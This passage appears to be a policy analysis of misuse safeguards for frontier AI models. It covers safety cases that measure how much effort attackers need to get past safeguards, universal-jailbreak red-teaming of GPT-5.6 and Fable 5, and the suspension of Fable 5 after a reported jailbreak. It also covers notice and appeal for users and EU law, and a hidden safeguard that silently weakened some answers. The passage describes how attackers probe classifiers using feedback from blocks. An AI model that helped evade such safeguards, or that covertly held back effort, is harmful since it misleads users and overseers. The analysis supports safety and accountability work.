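If a safeguard stops 90% of attempts, the attacker would need about 500 attempts, of which 450 would fail. The number of attempts rises in proportion to the number of steps, not exponentially, but 450 blocked requests should attract attention. The chain argument therefore relies heavily on the account layer, because blocks matter much more if they lead to a ban, and less if the attacker can easily open another account.

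The argument also fails if one technique works at every step. Someone with a universal jailbreak has to solve the problem once instead of 50 times. OpenAI therefore concentrates on finding universal jailbreaks and worries less about those that work for a single task.

Blocking steps also doesn't help if the attacker can do them elsewhere, with a weaker model, another provider or a skilled accomplice. And some harms don't require a long chain of steps, such as when one request may be enough to produce a message that tricks an elderly man out of his savings.

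### Measuring effort instead of blocks

A provider can avoid assuming that its layers fail independently by attacking the whole system and measuring how much work it takes to get through. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. Three of the paper's authors work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the paper follows the institute's five-step procedure for evaluating safeguards. The developer first states whom it wants to stop from doing what, then describes its safeguards, tests them, plans for testing after release, and combines the evidence into an argument.

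The paper's hypothetical developer wants to stop novices who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Novices here are people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Experts write a set of requests that such a person would need answered. A red team then tries to get the answers, and the developer records how many each member has obtained after each hour of work.

The developer tests bans separately because testers who keep losing their accounts can't do much testing. It tells them when they would have been banned and adds time to their totals. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to open new accounts despite identity checks.

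The result is *E*(*r*), the time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests. Someone who would make *Q* requests a day to an unprotected model needs *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests. With safeguards, they need *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days. The calculation assumes that safeguards only delay the answers and don't change the person's chance of success after receiving *r* of them.

The yearly risk is then

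*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* the average damage from a success, *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long people are willing to spend.

In an invented example, a project needs 100 answers, and 1% of the people who get them all succeed. At five requests a day, this takes 20 days, and 100 people a year are willing to spend that long, so one succeeds in an average year. If safeguards add 60 days of work, only eight people a year are willing to spend the 80 days needed, and the average falls to 0.08 successes a year. The safeguards have removed 92% of the risk, even though a patient attacker can still get every answer. If people would have achieved 0.03 successes a year without any AI, the model adds 0.05.

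In the same calculation, the extra 60 days could shrink to an hour if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps testing after release and promises to fix a serious weakness, or restrict access, within a month. In one simulation, the risk took three months to cross the limit after such a jailbreak appeared, because novices still needed time to carry out their projects. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the month is arbitrary and the inputs are highly uncertain.

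The method is well suited to slow projects such as making a biological weapon. Clymer and colleagues say the case is hard to make where a few requests can do significant harm, because an attacker who needs only three answers may finish before the developer notices. The method also measures novices, so it doesn't cover a criminal group that can pay specialists to find jailbreaks.

### What testers found in GPT-5.6 and Fable 5

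OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of actions each. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak had little effect on its capability. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0%. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, and the model solved none of the tasks with that jailbreak.

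Four private firms also tested the system for more than a month, and OpenAI says that before launch it addressed everything they found. But UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and some let the model complete long tasks such as developing exploits. The chain argument fails under exactly these conditions. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, but the institute expects further testing to turn up similar ones.

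An outsider would probably need much longer than a few hours, because the testers could see the classifiers' labels and the exact wording of the policy. A safety case would need an estimate of how much longer, but the system card doesn't give one.

AIxploria's *The US Government Just Pulled the Plug on Claude Fable 5* reports that the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5 before launch and found no universal jailbreak. This information presumably comes from Anthropic, which said at the end of June that nobody had found one yet.

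This is evidence that universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 are hard to find, but only weak evidence that none exist. If 20 equally skilled teams each searched for a week and found nothing, the chance that the next team succeeds could still be as high as 14% (the upper end of a 95% range). At that rate, 50 more teams would almost certainly include a successful one. A popular model faces far more than 50 people trying to break it, and later attackers can use techniques that nobody knew at the time of the test.

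The results don't establish that Fable 5 is safer than GPT-5.6, either. Testers may have had different amounts of time and information, and companies may define "universal" differently. Anthropic writes that making a model completely resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. Narrower jailbreaks can also remain when testers find no universal ones, and one of these led to Fable 5 being taken offline three days after its launch.

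### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners. The fullest independent account of the following days is Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relies mostly on unnamed sources.

On Thursday night, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers described getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. According to an official, the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models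 down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", without further details.

At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter placing the models under export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The order covered all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reproduces Anthropic's statement that the order also covered its own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

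The order wasn't aimed at most of those users. Anthropic said it suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time. An email address or payment card doesn't show citizenship, and even the identity checks in a trusted access programme may not cover it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for assessing users' nationality.

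Axios' sources and Anthropic disagreed about how serious Amazon's finding was. The sources described a jailbreak that gave access to dangerous parts of Mythos. Anthropic described a borderline case involving routine defensive work, within its safety margin. It pointed out that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the open Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could give the same answers.

If correct, the comparison is good evidence that these answers gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique itself, which might have produced something more dangerous on harder targets. To rule that out, Anthropic would need to have tested the technique on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic states in its post that the technique exposed no such abilities, but doesn't describe such a test.

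Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, gave some outside support to Anthropic's account. She told Axios that the researchers had found the flaws by asking questions ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed out of line with the report. She had read the report, though Anthropic had shown it to her. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by moving to fix the problem or pausing access. Both could be right, because a company can respond too slowly to a finding that later turns out to be minor.

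Anthropic trained a new classifier against the technique while the models were offline. It says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. By Anthropic's account, the harm prevented was small, but it gives no figure for how many additional harmless coding requests the classifier flags, so outsiders can't compare that harm with the work interrupted.

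The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* notes that a single filter aimed at one technique ended the 18-day standoff. Eighteen days is within the month that Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer allows itself, but the suspension cut off every legitimate user.

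The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's opinion would be significant because it belongs to the department that negotiated the models' return, but this is Anthropic's summary of that opinion. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that his department worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", which confirms the approval but doesn't describe the tests.

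If CAISI did judge the old safeguards to be that strong, the suspension is harder to justify as a response to weak protection. Officials may instead have been reacting to the model's abilities. One official told Axios that other companies' models fell short of Mythos, so the administration didn't regard them as national security threats, and that any model at Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. Anthropic has since promised to give the government earlier access to such models and their safeguards, and to notify it promptly of significant jailbreaks.

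### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to express how bad Amazon's finding was. After the suspension, Anthropic began work on one with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The Anthropic draft scores a jailbreak on four scales:

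| Scale | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets further beyond existing tools |
| Breadth | The technique works on more kinds of target or task |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into an attack takes less effort and skill |
| Discoverability | An attacker can obtain the technique more easily |

The sum of the scores determines the lowest level the jailbreak can receive. Assessors can raise the level, for example if the jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes more dangerous when combined with another. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.

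The baseline for measuring capability gain changes. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it just before then would have scored highly, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. A changing baseline makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it also means that a jailbreak is rated less severe whenever a competitor releases a more capable model with weak safeguards.

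The scale also weights help to experts more heavily than help to novices. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-5.6 includes moderately skilled people who attack large numbers of poorly protected systems. A jailbreak that saved thousands of these attackers a week of study each could do a lot of damage, even if it taught experts nothing new.

By Anthropic's account, the capability gain from the Amazon finding was close to zero, so the finding would probably have rated CJS-0 or CJS-1. Anthropic disputed the suspension, and the scale it drafted makes the cause of that suspension look minor. This is a good reason for someone other than the provider to assign the scores, though it doesn't make the scale wrong. Outsiders can at least test capability gain by giving the same task to other available models and comparing the results.

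## Notice, reasons and appeal

When a provider stops or changes a reply, its message is often the user's only evidence of what happened. The provider can use the message to explain that it intervened, which layer acted, why, and how to appeal. A user who knows that a classifier stopped one request and that her account is unaffected can rephrase the request instead of writing to support. To contest the decision, she needs to know the reason for it and where to send a complaint.

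### What the messages reveal

When a classifier stops a request, Anthropic gives the developer one of five categories: cybersecurity, biology, development of competing AI models, extraction of the model's reasoning, or general harms, which covers other parts of the usage policy. It also provides a sentence of explanation that the developer can display. If the stop doesn't fit a category, the category and explanation are both left empty, and the developer knows only that a classifier acted. Anthropic describes the empty fields as permanent, so checking again later won't help.

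A user who is told the category of harm may still not know what triggered the intervention. The school secretary whose inbox contained malware code would learn that her request could enable cyber harm, but not that an email from the IT department had triggered the classifier.

Anthropic's API marks a switch to a weaker model only in the reply where it happens. Later replies that come directly from the weaker model include that model's name but not the marker, so an app that checks only for the marker won't tell the user that those replies came from the weaker model.

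OpenAI's main error code for cybersecurity, "cyber_policy", is more ambiguous. OpenAI returns it when it has temporarily revoked access to a model and, for customers with zero data retention, also when it stops a single request. These customers can't tell from the code whether to rephrase the request or ask support to restore access. OpenAI's "identifier blocked" error does show that the restriction applies to one end user.

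By June 2026, OpenAI was using the notice "This content can't be shown", which is even vaguer than the older message about multiple flags because it doesn't name the subject, as that message did.

Many notices go to someone other than the person typing. OpenAI lets developers route warnings about a safety identifier to their own support staff, who decide what to tell the user. Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* reports that parents with linked accounts receive a notice if OpenAI removes their child for violating its rules on violence. An appeal can restore an account removed by mistake, perhaps over a gory short story, but it can't undo any conflict the notice has caused at home.

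### Which remedies correct the user's own case

Some complaints can change the outcome for the person who makes them, while others only help the provider improve its checks:

| Remedy at OpenAI | What it can do for this user |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-down button | Nothing directly; OpenAI uses the feedback to improve its systems |
| Support request about repeated blocks | Possibly help, but OpenAI promises no particular result |
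| Support request during a seven-day cyber limit | Restore access early |
| Appeal against a warning, suspension or closure | Reverse the decision |
| Trusted access | Loosen later checks, without deciding whether an earlier block was wrong |
| Complaint about a blocked identifier | Nothing, because OpenAI can't currently unblock it |

Someone with a single blocked request has the fewest options. OpenAI directs users to support only if its checks repeatedly block a clearly benign or authorised request. It asks for the exact message, the model, the time, the request ID if available, and a short redacted description of the task, and tells users to leave out proprietary data. That may prevent a penetration tester from including her best evidence, her contract with the client. If her employer has zero data retention, OpenAI hasn't kept the request, so support presumably has to rely on her description.

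Anthropic mostly deals with stopped requests by offering another model. This can solve the user's problem quickly, but nobody has to decide whether the classifier was right. When Anthropic doesn't recommend another model, as with requests for the model's reasoning, it tells developers to contact support if rewording the prompt also fails.

Decisions about accounts have a more formal appeal process. OpenAI gives its reason in the notice and includes an appeal link in the email. Users who can't open the email can appeal through an online form. They can appeal a warning as well as a closure, which matters because further violations after a warning can lead to permanent closure. Users who receive separate notices for a suspension and another penalty must use the link for the decision they want reviewed. OpenAI does not guarantee that a review will restore the account, and its help page gives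 no deadline for a decision.

The speed of an appeal matters most when the restriction is temporary. If OpenAI limits a security consultant's access for seven days and support takes five days to accept that it was a mistake, her appeal restores her access two days early. A decision after eight days would come too late to shorten the restriction.

### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

All of these remedies depend on the user knowing that the provider intervened. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a safeguard that users weren't supposed to notice.

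In its launch announcement, Anthropic listed three kinds of request that would fall back to Opus 4.8 (cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation) and promised to tell users whenever this happened. A fourth restriction appeared only in the 319-page system card. It applied to work on frontier language models, such as building the pipelines for their initial training, connecting many machines to train them, or designing chips for machine learning. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and users would not be told. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original in full.

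Anthropic named three methods as examples. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. A steering vector is a set of numbers the provider adds to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, which a provider could switch on only for flagged requests. The company didn't specify which method it would use for a given request.

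Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the methods caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with what it calls apparent distress. It says the released version did not increase the signs of distress.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect roughly 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). They may well send much more, which would lower the share, but the small overall figure is a poor guide to how often a laboratory training its own models would receive weakened answers.

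The company said it was concerned that Fable 5 could speed up other developers' work on models that were similarly risky but lacked similar safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that a technical restriction would also stop the developers most willing to break those terms.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes objections from people who often disagree about AI policy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led an Anthropic project to develop an AI scientist, thought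 concentrating these abilities in one company would slow scientific progress.

These objections are mainly to the restriction itself, so making it visible would not answer them. Other critics objected more to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use its visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, though he thought they could frustrate users. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI", and asked why Anthropic didn't use a visible classifier for AI research too. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* similarly defends Anthropic's right to keep others from using Fable to develop frontier models but calls the hidden method a serious mistake.

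Late on June 10, Anthropic gave in, according to Understanding AI. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right", a spokesperson told Goldman. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Lambert welcomed the change but didn't think it fully restored the trust Anthropic had lost.

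### The argument for hiding it

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation for originally choosing a hidden safeguard. According to the company, attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. By hiding the safeguard, Anthropic could release the model sooner and target the safeguard more narrowly, so that it interfered with fewer harmless users.

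An attacker probing a system learns from each visible block that one wording failed, and an automated search can use this information to find a wording that works. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* notes that the UK's AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's classifiers using this kind of feedback.

Hiding the block makes the feedback much noisier. Suppose Fable 5 normally solves 80% of an attacker's test tasks and the safeguard reduces this to 60%. The attacker would need to run about 80 tasks with the safeguard and 80 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A visible notice gives the same information after one request. A rival laboratory could easily run 160 tasks, but it might have to repeat the comparison for every wording it wanted to test. It would also need to know how well the unrestricted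 model performs. Commenters on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* disagreed about how hard this would be for someone who had never used that model.

The next premise is that a visible safeguard must catch more harmless users, because attackers will look for gaps near the boundary and it must block requests there too. One commenter reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine learning paper, which is some evidence for this. But by September, Anthropic was measuring so few false positives in this category that it charges for the blocked requests. A visible safeguard may therefore need to be broad only at first, while the provider improves it. Anthropic hasn't published an error rate for either the visible or the hidden version, so outsiders can't check how many harmless users the hidden one would have spared.

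A hidden safeguard can make fewer mistakes than a visible one and still waste more of harmless users' time, because each mistake can take longer to deal with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a visible safeguard wrongly flags 1,000 researchers, who each lose ten minutes finding another way to do the task, for a total of about 167 hours. A hidden safeguard wrongly flags only 100, but each spends three hours looking for an error that Fable 5 would normally have avoided, for a total of 300 hours.

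The argument also seems to apply to more dangerous subjects. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* asks why, if hidden interventions are harder to evade, Anthropic didn't use them against cyberattacks. One possible answer is that far more legitimate users ask about cybersecurity, so hiding interventions there would lose more trust. But that answer implies that secrecy does harm that the false positive rate doesn't measure.

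### What users lose

A user who can see that a fallback occurred can decide how much to rely on the answer. If the provider hides its interventions, she has to consider whether one caused each poor answer she gets.

Suppose that 10% of Fable 5's normal answers are poor, compared with 50% of those the safeguard weakens. If the safeguard affects 0.03% of a user's requests, it is active in only about 0.15% of the poor answers she receives, so she can reasonably ignore it. If it affects 30% of her requests, it is active in about 68% of the poor answers. A researcher whose work is close to the boundary doesn't know which of these figures applies to her. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that, of the many friends in safety research its author had spoken to, almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, and that they were extremely hesitant to use the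 model at all.

Hidden interventions can also spoil research and evaluations. If a graduate student asks Fable 5 to implement two training methods and the safeguard weakens only the second implementation, she may conclude that the second method is worse. Repeating the experiment may not help, because the safeguard may weaken the same code again. With a visible fallback, she could exclude the affected runs or redo both implementations with the same model. Understanding AI reports that critics had similar concerns about academic benchmarks.

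A user can't appeal an intervention she doesn't know about, or complain to the provider about it. Users' reports of wrongful blocks have helped Anthropic improve its earlier classifiers, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. Without such reports, the company knows less about its mistakes and is under less pressure to correct them. It could also gradually widen a hidden safeguard, and users would notice at most that the model seemed worse.

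Anthropic had disclosed the policy, though not prominently. It said that some answers might be weaker but didn't tell users which ones. ChatGPT users had made a similar complaint the previous September, when OpenAI began moving sensitive conversations to other models. One user quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* complained of "silent overrides". Unlike Anthropic, however, OpenAI wasn't trying to make the answers less useful.

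The Fable 5 policy also seems to contradict Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that, under the constitution, Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, and should not deceptively hold back. Training a model to be honest offers limited assurance if the provider can later change its behaviour for selected requests. A provider could use the same technique to make answers favour a company or government, and could target a particular group of people.

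Forethought proposes that AI companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that alter answers under certain conditions, and that they prominently disclose other interventions. Employees would then have a clear standard for reporting violations. It also proposes a "system spec" that describes how the whole product behaves, including the layers around the model. Outsiders would still find it hard to check whether a company was keeping its pledge, so Forethought expects independent verification to eventually replace voluntary pledges.

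A provider can keep some information from attackers without hiding the intervention. It could tell a user that a safeguard changed her answer but withhold the threshold, or even the category. An attacker would still learn that the attempt had failed, so this gives up the main security benefit of secrecy. But an honest user could look for help elsewhere, exclude the answer from her research, or complain. For work on language models, where most of those affected may be doing legitimate research, telling users about the intervention seems much better than slightly narrowing the filter.

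### Duties under European law

Two EU laws give people rights to reasons and review, though neither is an exact fit for a chatbot's safeguards. The Digital Services Act (2022) regulates services that carry or store other people's content. Article 17 requires a hosting service, which stores information at a user's request, to give reasons if it restricts the user's content, or suspends or terminates the user's account, because that content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The service must state the facts and the rule it relied on, whether it used automated tools, and how the user can seek redress.

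Article 20 also requires online platforms to run a free complaints system, which must stay open for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are decided, so software can't decide them alone. Under Article 21, users can take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision isn't binding. These two articles apply only to hosting services that also distribute users' content to the public, and most small companies are exempt.

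How far a chatbot counts as a hosting service is unsettled. Chatbots store users' conversations and uploaded files, but the provider's own model writes the answers. If a classifier stops an answer, the provider is restricting its model's text more than anything the user supplied, so Article 17 seems a poor fit. It fits an account ban better, because the provider may be closing the account over what the user typed.

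A private chat isn't distributed to the public, so a user banned for her prompts might have a right to reasons under Article 17 but no right to the complaints system in Article 20. This could differ for chats or custom assistants that users publish. Classifying a chatbot's web search as an online search engine wouldn't by itself create either right, because Article 17 covers hosting services and Article 20 covers online platforms.

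Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, 2016) restricts when a company can make a solely automated decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with her or if she has explicitly consented. In those cases, she can ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

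One blocked question about protein is very unlikely to affect a user significantly enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply, but a ban that cuts a freelance programmer off from the tool she uses to earn her living could. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so a firm that loses API access can't use Article 22 to demand a review, even if all its employees lose access as a result.

Article 22 can still apply to a decision that a human reviews. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated credit score was itself a decision where a lender relied heavily on it. By analogy, a misuse score could count as a decision if reviewers almost always follow it. But the credit agency and the lender were separate companies, so a court might view a provider's internal score differently.

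If Article 22 applies, an error code would hardly be an adequate explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that a person is entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula isn't sufficient. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must submit the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two interests. A provider could therefore argue that revealing its thresholds would help attackers, but it couldn't decide the question itself. The rule may also change, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to make it easier for companies to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract.

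The hidden Fable 5 safeguard would have been hard to challenge under either law. It did not close accounts, and a weakened answer to a programming question may not be significant enough for Article 22. A European user could have used her general GDPR right to request the personal data Anthropic held about her, which could include flags linked to her account, but she would first have had to suspect that such flags existed.

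EU consumer law may offer a better argument. Under the Digital Content Directive (2019), a digital service must perform as consumers can reasonably expect. A company can depart from this standard if it specifically tells the customer about the difference and she separately accepts it. A paragraph in a 319-page system card would probably not meet that condition. But the directive protects only consumers, and many of the people building language models with Fable 5 were presumably using it for business.
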